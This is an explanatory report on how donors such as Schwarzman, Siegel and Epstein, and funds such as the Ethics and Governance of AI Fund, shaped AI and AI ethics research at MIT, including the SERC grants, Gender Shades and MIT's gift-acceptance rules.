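MIT announced the gift on October 15, 2018, as the core of a $1 billion plan. MIT had already raised another $300 million and was looking for the rest, according to MIT News' *MIT reshapes itself to shape the future*. Schwarzman's gift was more than 15 times as large as Coefficient Giving's known commitments to AI work at MIT.

MIT News' *FAQ on the newly established MIT Stephen A. Schwarzman College of Computing* lists three costs: a building due around 2022, computing resources, and an endowment for 50 new professors. Half the professors would work entirely within the College, and half would also belong to another department. MIT expected to hire them all over about five years, enlarging its faculty by 5%.

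MIT also promised courses, public forums on AI policy, graduate fellowships in ethics and AI, and small research grants for professors. It accepted that it should stay out of some areas of AI for ethical reasons, and left the College's leaders to decide which. But none of the three costs it listed was for an ethics programme, although some of the new professors could work on ethics.

Schwarzman said he wanted America to stay competitive in AI, and hoped his gift would persuade the government to invest heavily too. He also wanted the technology to benefit everyone, especially people whose jobs it would change. He warned that unchecked advances in computing "could ultimately hurt more people than they help." He didn't mention extinction or loss of human control in the announcement.

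### What could the donor decide?

Rafael Reif, then MIT's president, said Schwarzman "won't be engaged in running the academic side" and had set "no conditions", according to The Tech's *MIT to launch $1 billion College of Computing in September 2019* (2018). MIT said the first dean and other academic leaders would largely determine the College's focus.

Schwarzman seems to have paid for something MIT already wanted. In September 2017, MIT's winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, had called for a school of computing. In *A step into the future*, a letter to the university, Reif (2018) wrote that discussions of the plan began more than a year before the announcement, first with the Executive Committee of MIT's board and then with department heads. But Reif also thanked Schwarzman for his "encouragement, insight and visionary support", so Schwarzman may have influenced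 the plan before it was made public.

A donor who sets no conditions can still change a university for decades by paying for an endowment. In a hypothetical case, if MIT invests $5 million for one professorship and spends 5% of it a year, it has $250,000 a year indefinitely for the professor's salary and other costs. The donor can't threaten to stop paying once MIT has the money, but the post stays in computing long after the donor has lost interest or died. The Tech asked Reif why he had chosen AI over other priorities, and he answered that computing would help with everything else, including climate change. That may be right, but MIT didn't create 50 new faculty positions for climate scientists.

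### The letter in The Tech

On February 14, 2019, less than two weeks before the launch celebrations, MIT's student newspaper published a letter of protest, The Tech's *Celebrating war criminals at MIT’s ‘ethical’ College of Computing* (2019). Its 18 signatories were students, alumni, staff and three professors, including the philosopher Sally Haslanger. They made three main complaints about Schwarzman:

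- He had advised President Trump.
- Blackstone had spent millions of dollars opposing an affordable housing measure in California.
- He had hosted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, after Blackstone received a $20 billion investment from the Saudi government.

The Saudi complaint was the most serious, because the signatories blamed the crown prince for mass suffering in Yemen and for jailing activists in Saudi Arabia. It was also awkward for MIT, which had hosted the crown prince and had just decided to keep its own Saudi ties.

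The signatories objected even more strongly to Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. They accused him of backing dictators in Indonesia and Chile and organising the secret bombing of Cambodia and Laos. They wanted MIT to cancel the celebrations and apologise for inviting him. If MIT did not, they urged people to boycott the celebrations. They also invited everyone to an alternative event on February 26. They criticised the choice of Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, to help guide ethical computing, because they thought he had dismissed the idea of privacy.

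The letter says very little about AI. The signatories argued that nobody could trust a college to take ethics seriously if it honoured people like Schwarzman and Kissinger. They didn't predict that Schwarzman would block a study or pick a professor, so Reif's assurance that the donor would stay out of academic decisions didn't address their objection. But the College's professors could do excellent work on ethics even if every complaint about the two men were true.

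In their statements to the press, neither MIT nor Blackstone addressed the specific complaints. Kary (2019) reported in *Schwarzman College at MIT Spurs Outcry by Students, Faculty* that MIT's provost, Martin Schmidt, called the launch a "historic moment" and a chance to consider AI's impact on society. Blackstone said that advancing AI responsibly "should transcend politics" and that Schwarzman was proud to support open discussion of the technology.

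Kissinger spoke on February 28 as planned. Protesters gathered nearby under a banner that read "Celebrating Complicity with a Billionaire and War Criminal", according to The Tech's *Henry Kissinger speaks at College of Computing celebration* (2019). Kissinger said that arms control had depended on countries being open about their weapons, and that this openness would be very hard to achieve with AI. He also warned that AI lets governments watch their whole population instantly.

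Other contributors to The Tech had more practical worries. One complained that the groups planning the College lacked experts on ethics. Another asked how the College could teach ethics when its first dean, Dan Huttenlocher, was on Amazon's board. He was also on the board of the glassmaker Corning and chaired the board of the MacArthur Foundation, a large charitable funder, according to The Tech's *Dan Huttenlocher named College of Computing dean* (2019). These critics were probably right to focus on the people planning and leading the College, since a dean has far more say than a donor in how a college runs day to day.

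### Who got the new posts?

The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing reports that by mid-2026, 20 professors had joined it in posts shared with other departments, against a target of 25. It is less clear how many of the 25 posts within the College itself are filled. The College had hired or was welcoming 50 people by June 2024 (MIT Schwarzman College of Computing, 2024), and MIT AeroAstro's *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing welcomes 11 new faculty for 2025* adds another 11. Some of these 61 people took over existing posts rather than new ones.

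If 20 of the 61 are in shared posts, about 41 are in computing posts, more than enough to fill the other 25. MIT doesn't say how many of the 41 hold new posts, so the total filled could be from about 20 to 45 of the 50. The College listed its searches for computing professors as closed in May 2026, which might mean that it had finished hiring or only that the hiring season was over. MIT is behind its original schedule, because at least five shared posts were still empty nearly eight years after the announcement.

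The shared professors come from a wide range of departments, including these:

| Area | Departments |
|---|---|
| Science and engineering | Aeronautics, brain science, chemical engineering, earth science, mechanical engineering, nuclear engineering |
| Humanities, arts and social science | History, media studies, music, philosophy, political science |
| Design and management | Architecture, the Media Lab's academic programme, the Sloan School |

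MIT therefore kept much of its promise to bring computing to other subjects. It chose the six areas for these searches through a university-wide planning process, and there is no sign that Schwarzman took part. Few of the shared professors seem to work mainly on AI's dangers. The clearest exception is Manish Raghavan, who studies discrimination by algorithms. None is an obvious specialist in loss of human control over AI.

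Schmidt Sciences named five MIT professors as AI2050 fellows in 2026, and at least three of them, Raghavan, Bailey Flanigan and Yunha Hwang, were hired through the College. Schwarzman's endowment may help pay their salaries, while Eric Schmidt's charity pays for some of their research. A list of their research grants would therefore omit the gift that may have brought them to MIT.

### Ethics on a small budget

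The College's programme on Social and Ethical Responsibilities of Computing (SERC) awarded its first seed grants in 2024, almost six years after MIT promised them. A seed grant is a small award that lets a researcher test an idea before seeking more money. SERC also holds research symposia and runs an essay contest on the future of computing, with a top prize of $10,000 (The Tech, 2025).

*Inaugural SERC seed grants aim to advance ethical and responsible computing practices* (Park, 2024) describes the first round of grants. *Second round of SERC seed grants awarded to MIT scholars* (Diehl, 2025) and *SERC awards third round of seed grants to MIT researchers* (Diehl, 2026) cover the next two.

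| Round | Proposals | Projects funded | Limit per project | Most the round could cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Nearly 70 | 16 | $100,000 | $1.60 million |
| June 2025 | Over 65 | 8 | $75,000 | $0.60 million |
| August 2026 | Over 70 | 8 | $92,000 | $0.74 million |

The three rounds together cost at most $2.94 million, if the limits apply to each project. That is less than 1% of Schwarzman's gift and less than a quarter of what Open Philanthropy awarded FutureTech in 2022 alone. Professors want more of this money than there is, since SERC turned down nearly nine in ten proposals in each of the last two rounds.

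MIT doesn't appear to publish SERC's budget or funding sources. As of April 2026, MIT's *2025 Reports to the President* contained annual reports from the museum, the ombuds office and dozens of other units, but none from SERC or the College's dean. The gift might pay for SERC, or MIT might use other donations or its own unrestricted money.

About four of the 32 funded projects are on alignment. The table groups all 32 based on their titles and short descriptions, so some could fit in more than one row.

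| Main subject | Example | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and inclusion | Fairer allocation of kidneys | 8 |
| Democracy, regulation and public information | Labels for AI-generated content | 6 |
| Health care, education and work | Nurses' and other frontline workers' say over AI | 5 |
| Alignment | AI systems that follow human norms of cooperation | 4 |
| Testing and failure | Why groups of AI agents fail | 3 |
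| Markets, environment and other subjects | The effects of data centres | 6 |

None of the 32 projects is plainly about catastrophe. Five of them (16%), four on alignment and one on groups of AI agents, could bear on it, but most of these have more immediate uses. For example, Dylan Hadfield-Menell is developing a tool that helps groups of people write a specification, a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. The tool could one day help people agree on limits for a very powerful system, but the project's stated purpose is democratic governance. In another project, Flanigan and the political theorist Bernardo Zacka are studying what goes wrong when algorithms replace officials, such as when software refuses a family in trouble for whom a caseworker might have bent a rule.

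Joshua Tenenbaum's project on cooperative norms seems to continue an earlier interest. FLI, a funder worried about extinction, supported his work on fair cooperation in 2018, and SERC, a university ethics programme, chose him for a similar subject six years later. Both found his work useful, so a project's subject doesn't always show what its funder is worried about.

SERC's choices are almost the reverse of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for safety proposals, which left out discrimination and jobs. Researchers who study catastrophic risk may seldom apply to SERC because they can seek much more than $92,000 elsewhere, so its choices don't show that it is biased against their work. The titles of the roughly 170 rejected proposals would settle the question, but MIT hasn't released them.

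The grants also show little sign of Schwarzman's politics. Panels of professors chose the projects, which include studies of humanitarian immigration, property taxes that fall hardest on poorer owners, and ways to regulate the companies that supply AI. A donor trying to protect Blackstone or please President Trump is unlikely to have picked these topics.

The panels had a different problem in the first round because Nikos Trichakis, then SERC's interim associate dean, was one of the kidney project's two leaders. He may have applied before he took the job or stayed out of the decision, but the announcement lists him in both roles without explaining how MIT handled the overlap. According to the MIT Office of the Provost's *Leadership announcements from around the Institute*, the philosopher Brian Hedden, one of the professors in shared posts, became co-associate dean in January 2026.

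### David Siegel's five roles

David Siegel is much more involved in the College than Schwarzman appears to be. He earned his PhD at MIT's AI laboratory in 1991 and co-founded Two Sigma, an investment firm that uses AI to make trading decisions. In 2025, MIT renamed its Quest for Intelligence after the Siegel family. The Quest studies how brains produce intelligence and how machines could do the same. MIT Better World's *At MIT, a Continued Commitment to Understanding Intelligence* says the "major gift" from Siegel's foundation also supports the College, but doesn't give the amount.

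In September 2026, David Siegel became an MIT Innovation Fellow for the academic year, working with the College on how AI can speed up science. *MIT welcomes David Siegel SM ’86, PhD ’91* (MIT News, 2026) also lists his other positions.

| Role | What it lets him do |
|---|---|
| Donor | Decide which parts of MIT get his foundation's money |
| Life member of the MIT Corporation, the governing board | Help to oversee the whole university |
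| Co-chair of the College's External Advisory Committee | Advise on strategy and assess the College's progress |
| Innovation Fellow | Help MIT's leaders find new uses of AI in science |
| Founder of Open Athena, a nonprofit | Supply AI engineers and computing power to university laboratories |

Until some time in 2026 he was also on the Corporation's Executive Committee, the group with which Reif first discussed the College. He was still on it in January, so he was probably a member when MIT renamed the Quest.

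These roles let Siegel take an idea most of the way from suggestion to research. If he concludes as a fellow that MIT's biologists need their own large AI model, he can recommend it to the College as co-chair of its advisory committee, offer engineers through Open Athena, pay for some of it through his foundation and later help judge whether it worked. Another donor could do one or two of these things. A professor who thought the College should spend the money on research on AI's dangers would have to persuade colleagues who already had an offer of staff and funding for something else.

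None of the five roles appears to let him hire professors or choose SERC's projects, and there is no evidence that he has discouraged research on risk. His foundation also funds work on how technology affects society. He supported MIT's research on brains and minds before the Quest existed, and he says he doesn't care whether the Quest's work has commercial uses. MIT presumably keeps asking for his advice because he shares so many of its interests.

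The College also has a second group of outside advisers, which includes Google Cloud's chief operating officer and gives the dean "guidance and strategic direction", according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *Dean’s Advisory Council*. Universities normally expect board members to step aside from votes in which they have an interest. That protects formal decisions but not advice, which is most of what Siegel and the other advisers offer.

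## Did donors steer the Media Lab's work on AI ethics?

From 2017, a fund set up by technology investors and foundations gave the MIT Media Lab $6.2 million for work on AI ethics. The donors helped run the fund, but there is little sign that they dictated anyone's conclusions. In 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked at the lab, made the broader charge that academic talk of "ethical AI" helped technology companies avoid binding laws. He had good evidence about one industry group that the Media Lab belonged to, but much weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

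### Who ran the fund?

The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund began on January 10, 2017, with $27 million, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). GeekWire reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Omidyar Network, the investment group of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, promised $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, added $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta each added $1 million. None of the five was an AI company, though Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board.

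Donors and recipients ran the fund together. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* lists Hoffman, Omidyar and Knight's president among the fund's "principals", alongside the Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, and leaders of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The Miami Foundation administered the fund. A steering committee of 18 members, 6 of whom could vote, hired Tim Hwang, formerly Google's policy lead on AI, as director.

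The Miami Foundation later commissioned an evaluation from Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who counted $23.3 million in awards from the fund. The Media Lab and the Berkman Klein Center shared $14.5 million of it. Another $8.1 million went to people and organisations that Hwang or the two institutions already knew. Only $750,000, about 3%, went through an open call, so a researcher unknown to Hwang and both institutions would have struggled to get funding.

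TechCrunch (2017) reported that the fund made its first grants in July 2017. They concentrated on the quality of news and information, criminal justice, and self-driving cars (MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*). Human extinction was not among these areas, although the fund later gave $250,000 to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Open Philanthropy also supported. It is unclear whether the donors or the two institutions chose the three areas.

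The Media Lab's projects included these:

- Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash
- Gobo, a tool that lets people change how software sorts their social media posts
- research on risk scores, which courts use to predict whether someone awaiting trial will commit a crime or fail to appear
- a study of whether women and men describe heart pain differently (it found no difference)

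Moral Machine had already collected 2.5 million responses by the time Knight wrote its FAQ, so the donors selected a project that was already under way. The heart study used AI for medicine and had little to do with AI's dangers.

### What did Ochigame witness?

Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in Ito's AI ethics group. He stopped working there in August 2019, when Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December he published his account, *The Invention of “Ethical AI”*, in The Intercept.

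Ochigame distinguished three ways a government can treat a technology. It can pass no law and rely on companies' voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that don't much reduce profits, or restrict or ban the technology. He argued that companies prefer the first two, and that research on "fair" algorithms helps them by making a political question look like a fault in the software.

Some of his claims rest on much better evidence than others.

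| Claim | Ochigame's basis for it |
|---|---|
| Four Media Lab researchers objected to the industry group's work in December 2018 | He was one of them and quotes their emails |
| Ito thought the group diluted the laboratory's objections | He quotes Ito's message to David Siegel |
| Ito and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman agreed that "AI ethics" had become "whitewashing" | He was at the meeting and quotes Ito's message planning it |
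| Ito advised Eric Schmidt on which AI ethicists to fund | Ito told him |
| Silicon Valley promoted ethical AI as a lobbying strategy | He inferred it from companies' announcements, funding and staff |
| Most well-funded research on ethical AI suits the companies | His own judgement, without a count |

Ito and Suleyman did not respond to requests for comment. Readers therefore have only the messages that Ochigame chose to quote.

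The industry group was the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. The Media Lab was a member. In November 2018 the Partnership's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement on a California law that would replace cash bail and expand the use of risk scores. The Media Lab researchers thought courts shouldn't use the scores at all, because police records reflect whom the police choose to arrest. They complained that the draft treated the problem as solvable with better data.

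The staff added a sentence saying that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame thought this was weak. He also pointed out that it did not hurt the big companies' business, since none of them sold risk scores for bail decisions.

Ito seems to have agreed with his researchers. He told Siegel, the investor who now holds several positions at MIT, that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say", but the Media Lab stayed in the Partnership. Ochigame's group had argued that the lab was free to leave because foundations and individuals had paid for the ethics fund. If so, the fund's donors were not the reason Ito stayed. He may have valued his contacts in the industry, as Ochigame believed, or hoped to improve the Partnership from inside.

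Access Now's later resignation from the Partnership supports Ochigame's view of it. The digital rights group, which the ethics fund also supported, left in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

The story about Schmidt is harder to assess. Ochigame writes that Ito once asked him whether Schmidt's foundation should support a particular professor. The professor later served, like Ito, as a consultant to a Pentagon board that Schmidt chaired. Ochigame doesn't name the professor or say whether Schmidt took the advice. If the account is right, Ito had at least as much influence on Schmidt as Schmidt had on him. That influence would also have given ethicists who wanted Schmidt's money a reason not to annoy Ito.

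Ochigame's claim that a corporate lobby "conjured" the field goes well beyond this evidence. His interview with Cynthia Dwork, lead author of an influential 2012 paper on fairness in algorithms, does lend it some support. She told him that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and that her managers at Microsoft encouraged the work because they wanted an advertising service "free of regulatory problems". But people outside the companies also had reasons to take up AI ethics. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found racial bias in software that courts used, and false stories spread widely on social media during the American election.

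### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini did the best-known Media Lab research to embarrass technology companies. It began as a master's thesis, according to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, and became a paper with Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classifies people in photographs as male or female.

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries because light-skinned people made up about 80% or more of the faces in two existing collections. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three darkest types as "darker".

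| Company | Darker women misclassified | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the last column might have thought all three products worked fairly well for everybody. Worse photographs from the African parliaments could have explained some of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were clear and consistent. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there and nobody else. The study didn't test whether software can identify a particular person, which is what police usually want it to do.

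Gender Shades names no funder, so it is unclear who paid for the research. Buolamwini and Gebru ran their tests in April and May 2017, before the ethics fund made its first grants. Etulain and colleagues list a sample of 256 works that the fund supported, and none has Buolamwini as its lead author. Gender Shades therefore can't show that the fund's donors tolerated hostile research. It is better evidence about MIT, which let a student publish IBM's failures only months after setting up a joint AI laboratory with the company.

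IBM and Microsoft responded that they were improving their software. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later in 2018, the error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. They also tested Amazon's product for the first time. It misclassified 31.4% of darker women, and Amazon disputed their method. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a national law was in place.

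These responses fit Ochigame's argument better than they first appear to. Buolamwini and Gebru asked for technical adjustments, namely balanced test data and error rates broken down by group, and not for the restrictions that Ochigame thought companies feared most. After some bad publicity, a company that makes these adjustments has a better product to sell, including to the police.

### Bans that the fund helped to win

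A stronger counterexample is the fund's $500,000 grant to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts, which hired a policy lawyer and campaigned against government use of face surveillance. The ACLU credits the money with helping it to win at least seven local bans. Ochigame criticised the fund, but it may have helped to pay for the ban in Somerville, Massachusetts, which he praised as an example of the strict law that companies oppose.

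The Media Lab also used its own grant to oppose risk scores. With the Berkman Klein Center, it drafted a letter urging the Massachusetts legislature to investigate them more thoroughly, and legislators changed their bill accordingly. Two of the letter's sponsors were, in effect, also principals of the fund, so the donors evidently tolerated colleagues who wanted tighter rules. But as with the Partnership's statement, the big companies had no sales at stake.

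Other grants produced the milder remedies that Ochigame had in mind. Amazon, for example, took a bias test from research the fund supported at Oxford and added it to a product for its cloud customers. The ACLU's grant was only about 2% of the total, so one campaign doesn't show what the whole fund was for. The evaluators also relied heavily on self-reports from grantees, who have good reason to claim credit for a new law.

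### Replies to Ochigame

Nobody at MIT or in the fund appears to have published a point-by-point reply. Downes, a Canadian education researcher, commented on the Schmidt story that much of this probably happens all the time, and not just in ethics. He is probably right, but a common practice can still give a few well-connected people too much say over who gets funded.

Others thought Ochigame had been too gentle. DataEthics' *Follow the Money* suggested that technology companies "buy" academia more than they manipulate it. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had made a similar accusation eight months before Ochigame. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), he said that companies had created an industry of "ethics washing", by which he meant organising ethical debates to put off real regulation.

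Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022) reprinted the essay in *Economies of Virtue*, a book about who pays for AI ethics. They admitted that they had needed a grant themselves and had noticed that AI ethics was "eminently fundable". The grant was only 9,000 Australian dollars, but they described steering more candidly than most academics do. They also discussed "ethics bashing", the philosopher Elettra Bietti's term for attacks that treat all ethics as a corporate trick.

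Harcourt (2026), who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, warned in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that people can also criticise AI to avoid responsibility for the values and behaviour it has picked up from them. This may be true of the public, but it doesn't address a complaint about a lobby group's statement on bail.

Ochigame also disclosed his own connection to Omidyar, one of the fund's two biggest donors. Omidyar funded The Intercept, which published Ochigame's article attacking the fund. Ochigame declined a fee for the article.

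### What became of the fund?

The fund closed in 2022. The Berkman Klein Center received three annual grants, the last in 2019, but the Media Lab received only two, the last in 2018. A third would have been due at about the time Ito resigned over Epstein, so the scandal may be why the lab didn't receive it, though the evaluators don't give a reason. They found that the fund had not led to lasting collaboration between the two institutions and that their AI ethics courses appeared to have ended.

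One of the fund's smaller grants had a more lasting effect. The $166,714 grant helped turn a small workshop on fairness in machine learning into an independent annual conference, whose sponsors also included Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Buolamwini and Gebru presented Gender Shades there in 2018. By 2022, researchers were presenting papers at the conference about its dependence on corporate money.

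## How does MIT decide which money to refuse?

MIT looks mainly at a donor's character and at legal and security risks. It wrote most of its current rules after news broke in 2019 that it had taken money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, nearly half of it to support AI researchers. Under the rules, staff should reject gifts that restrict academic freedom, but donors can still choose which subjects to fund.

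### Epstein's ten gifts

In 2008 Jeffrey Epstein, a financier, pleaded guilty in Florida to soliciting prostitution and procuring a minor for prostitution. MIT's governing board later hired the law firm Goodwin Procter to investigate his dealings with the university. The firm's *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein’s Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) lists ten gifts from Epstein totaling $850,000, nine of them made after his conviction.

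| Whom the money supported | Dates | Gifts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research | 2002 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Seth Lloyd, a physicist and engineer | 2012 and 2017 | 3 | $225,000 |
| Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, to spend as he chose | 2013 | 1 | $100,000 |
| Joscha Bach, who builds computer models of the mind | 2013 and 2014 | 3 | $300,000 |
| Neri Oxman, a designer at the Media Lab | 2015 and 2017 | 2 | $125,000 |

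Minsky and Bach, the two AI researchers, account for $400,000, or 47%. None of the ten gifts was specifically for research on AI's dangers.

Minsky was already a famous MIT professor when Epstein gave money for his work, but Bach was not yet at MIT when Epstein introduced him to Ito in 2013. The Media Lab hired Bach in large part because Epstein was subsidising the cost. Bach may have deserved the job anyway, but a donor had in effect picked an AI researcher for MIT.

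Epstein exaggerated his role in science, so his claims about what he funded are unreliable. His website listed the physicist Frank Wilczek, an early adviser to the Future of Life Institute, as a recipient, but Wilczek denied it and the lawyers found no such gift. Ito told the lawyers that Kevin Esvelt, whose group later tested chatbots on biological weapons, had met Epstein in Ito's office in 2016 to discuss his research. The lawyers list no gift for Esvelt's work either.

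### Who approved the money?

Epstein told Lloyd he was sending two payments of $50,000 "to see if the line jingles". They were his first gifts to MIT after his conviction, and Lloyd got them past the university's staff by giving only the name of Epstein's assistant. MIT's fundraisers learned of the conviction before the second payment arrived, but nobody told the university's leaders.

In June 2013 Jeffrey Newton, who ran MIT's fundraising, was planning to return Epstein's first gift to the Media Lab. Ito objected and, by Newton's account, suggested ways to hide the source, such as having Epstein swap donations with another foundation. Newton, general counsel Gregory Morgan and treasurer Israel Ruiz settled on a compromise in which MIT would take Epstein's money if the gifts were small, anonymous and unrestricted. These three senior administrators approved the later gifts.

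Staff then relabelled Epstein's donations since his conviction as anonymous in MIT's database and stopped sending him thank-you letters from the president. Nobody the lawyers interviewed could remember MIT making any other donor anonymous on its own initiative. Epstein advertised his support for MIT anyway.

Requiring Epstein's gifts to be "unrestricted" could have limited his influence over research, but MIT didn't stick to that condition. Five months later it accepted $150,000 from him for Bach. When Ruiz restated the conditions in 2017, he listed anonymity, no publicity and no "substantial funding of the operations". The requirement that gifts be "small" was also loose, since Ruiz had told Ito in December 2014 that gifts below $10 million would be acceptable.

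Morgan gave a better reason for keeping the gifts small in 2017, when he wrote that a gift was too large if a reasonable person might doubt whether MIT, or the particular recipient, could still make judgements independently of the donor. He and Ruiz put the limit at about $5 million a year. MIT could easily have done without Epstein's $300,000 for Bach, but Bach probably wouldn't have had the job without it, so by Morgan's test the gifts were too large.

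Some of the people Ito consulted argued that society is better off when bad people's money pays for good work. That might be true of money that buys the donor nothing, but Epstein got at least nine visits to campus and a famous name to use on his websites. Ito was also a poor judge of the question, because Epstein had put $1.25 million into Ito's private business ventures, more than Epstein gave MIT.

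Ito resigned on September 7, 2019, after The New Yorker reported on his dealings with Epstein. Braceras and colleagues concluded that the three administrators made serious errors of judgement but broke no MIT policy, because MIT had no policy on controversial donors. They also found that President Reif had no part in the decisions, although he had unknowingly signed a thank-you letter to Epstein in 2012. MIT News reported that MIT placed Lloyd on paid leave.

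Epstein also claimed to have arranged $2 million for the Media Lab from Bill Gates and $5 million from the investor Leon Black. Gates denied that Epstein was involved in his gift, and the lawyers found no evidence that either man had passed on Epstein's money. Axios' *MIT investigation reveals Epstein-related loophole* (2020) suggested that Ito's idea of swapping donations seemed to have worked anyway. That goes beyond the evidence, but a swap would be very hard to detect because MIT's records would show only the second donor.

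Congress and the Justice Department have released many more of Epstein's papers since late 2025. Goodwin Procter had limited access to private emails, text messages and deleted files, so the new papers could reveal payments that bypassed MIT. Lloyd had already admitted to one, a $60,000 gift in 2005 or 2006 that he put in his own bank account. It is unclear whether the new releases add anything about money for AI research at MIT.

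### The rules that followed

MIT set up two committees in the fall of 2019. One, under the economist Tavneet Suri, wrote principles for judging donors and partners. The other, under the physicist Peter Fisher, studied how MIT solicits and accepts gifts. Fisher and Suri explained the committees' proposals to the faculty in *The Ad Hoc Committees on Principles and Processes* (2020). Both committees submitted final reports in January 2021, according to The Tech's *Ad hoc faculty committees formed in response to MIT’s Epstein ties release* (2021).

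Suri's committee wrote two lists of questions, one for individuals and one for organisations. A bad answer to a "red light" question should stop the gift unless the donor's supporters win an appeal, while a bad answer to a "yellow light" question calls for discussion. The table applies some of the questions in MIT's *Guidelines for Outside Engagements* (2021) to Epstein. The list for individuals also covers foundations funded by one person, so Epstein couldn't have avoided it by giving through his own foundation.

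| Question | Light | Epstein's case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the donor have a felony conviction? | Red, or yellow if there are mitigating circumstances | Yes |
| Does the gift restrict academic freedom? | Red | Apparently not |
| Would you publicly disclose taking the money? | Yellow | No, MIT insisted on secrecy |
| Would you let the donor visit and meet students? | Yellow | Ito did, and some of his staff objected |
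| Could the gift commit MIT to a dogma or political agenda? | Yellow | Apparently not |

The questions would probably have stopped Epstein, but only because of his crimes and the secrecy. None of them covers whether a donor should be able to place a researcher of his choice in a laboratory, so a donor with a clean record could do what Epstein did for Bach and be approved.

MIT adopted the questions but gave professors much less power than the committees wanted. Fisher and Suri had described a Gift Acceptance Committee of 18, half of them professors chosen by the faculty's own governing bodies, with students and a postdoc among the rest. MIT reports that the actual committee has six members: the provost, the treasurer, the vice president for research, the vice provost for international activities and two professors. The provost selects the professors after consulting the chair of the faculty.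 The committee advises the provost, who also chairs it.

A group of senior staff checks smaller gifts and passes doubtful ones to the committee. Reif wrote in *Future of gift acceptance* that the committee reviewed about 150 gifts and the staff group nearly 600 during a six-month trial in 2021, but he didn't say how many they refused. For the trial, MIT lowered the amount that triggers a committee review, and it raised it again afterwards.

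The committee keeps permanent records of its decisions and reasons, and Reif said the provost would report to the faculty and the governing board every year. But MIT doesn't appear to publish a list of gifts it has refused, and only people with an MIT account can read its full Gift Policy Guide. In its *General Gift Acceptance Principles*, MIT promises to keep donors' names private on request, as far as the law allows, though some people inside MIT will know who they are.

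MIT can keep money from a donor it can't identify. According to MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions*, after a year of trying to trace the donor, the university moves the gift to an unrestricted fund, which at least removes the donor's say over how MIT spends it. Robert Millard, who chaired the governing board's executive committee, told Goodwin Procter that a donor may ask for anonymity but a university shouldn't insist on secrecy. MIT's published rules cover donors' requests for anonymity but don't mention MIT imposing it.

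### Why did MIT keep its Saudi sponsors?

In October 2018 Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in Istanbul. One of the men involved had visited MIT that March with the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman. Reif asked Richard Lester, who oversaw MIT's international work, whether the university should cut its Saudi ties.

*Review and Reassessment of MIT's Relationships with the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (Lester, 2019) gives figures that MIT does not normally disclose. Saudi sponsors paid about $7.2 million for research in the latest fiscal year, supporting 48 lead researchers. The oil company Aramco was the largest sponsor. Most of the projects Lester described were about energy, chemistry or computer models of systems such as cities and water supplies, so this money probably had little to do with AI risk. Ending all income from Saudi government bodies and universities would have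 cut MIT's budget by only about 0.2%.

Lester thought administrators should very rarely stop a professor's existing research. He recommended letting professors continue their projects if they wanted to, and Reif agreed. In *MIT and Saudi engagement* (2019), Reif condemned the murder but argued that cutting ties would abandon Saudi students and scientists who were trying to improve their country.

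Most people who commented on Lester's draft disagreed with it. Of 42 professors, 24 strongly opposed continuing to work with the Saudi government and 7 more leaned toward opposing it. Some argued that Aramco and the national science agency couldn't be separated from the crown prince, who controlled both. A group of philosophers accused Lester of "a crude and untenable consequentialism" for weighing human rights against the benefits of research. Lester replied that some weighing is unavoidable, for example if a brutal government offers to help fight climate change.

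MIT would have lost little money by leaving, which supports Lester's claim that it didn't stay for the money. But his solution left the decision mainly to the researchers whose students and projects depended on the funding, and they had much more to lose than MIT did.

### China and the "elevated-risk" list

In April 2019 MIT announced extra checks on projects that involve China (including Hong Kong), Russia or Saudi Arabia, according to The Tech's *MIT instates new review process for ‘elevated-risk’ international proposals* (2019). It also ended its funding ties with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, citing US federal investigations. The South China Morning Post reported that the new checks worried academics in Hong Kong. Hong Kong Polytechnic University, which worked with MIT, said the checks might slow approvals.

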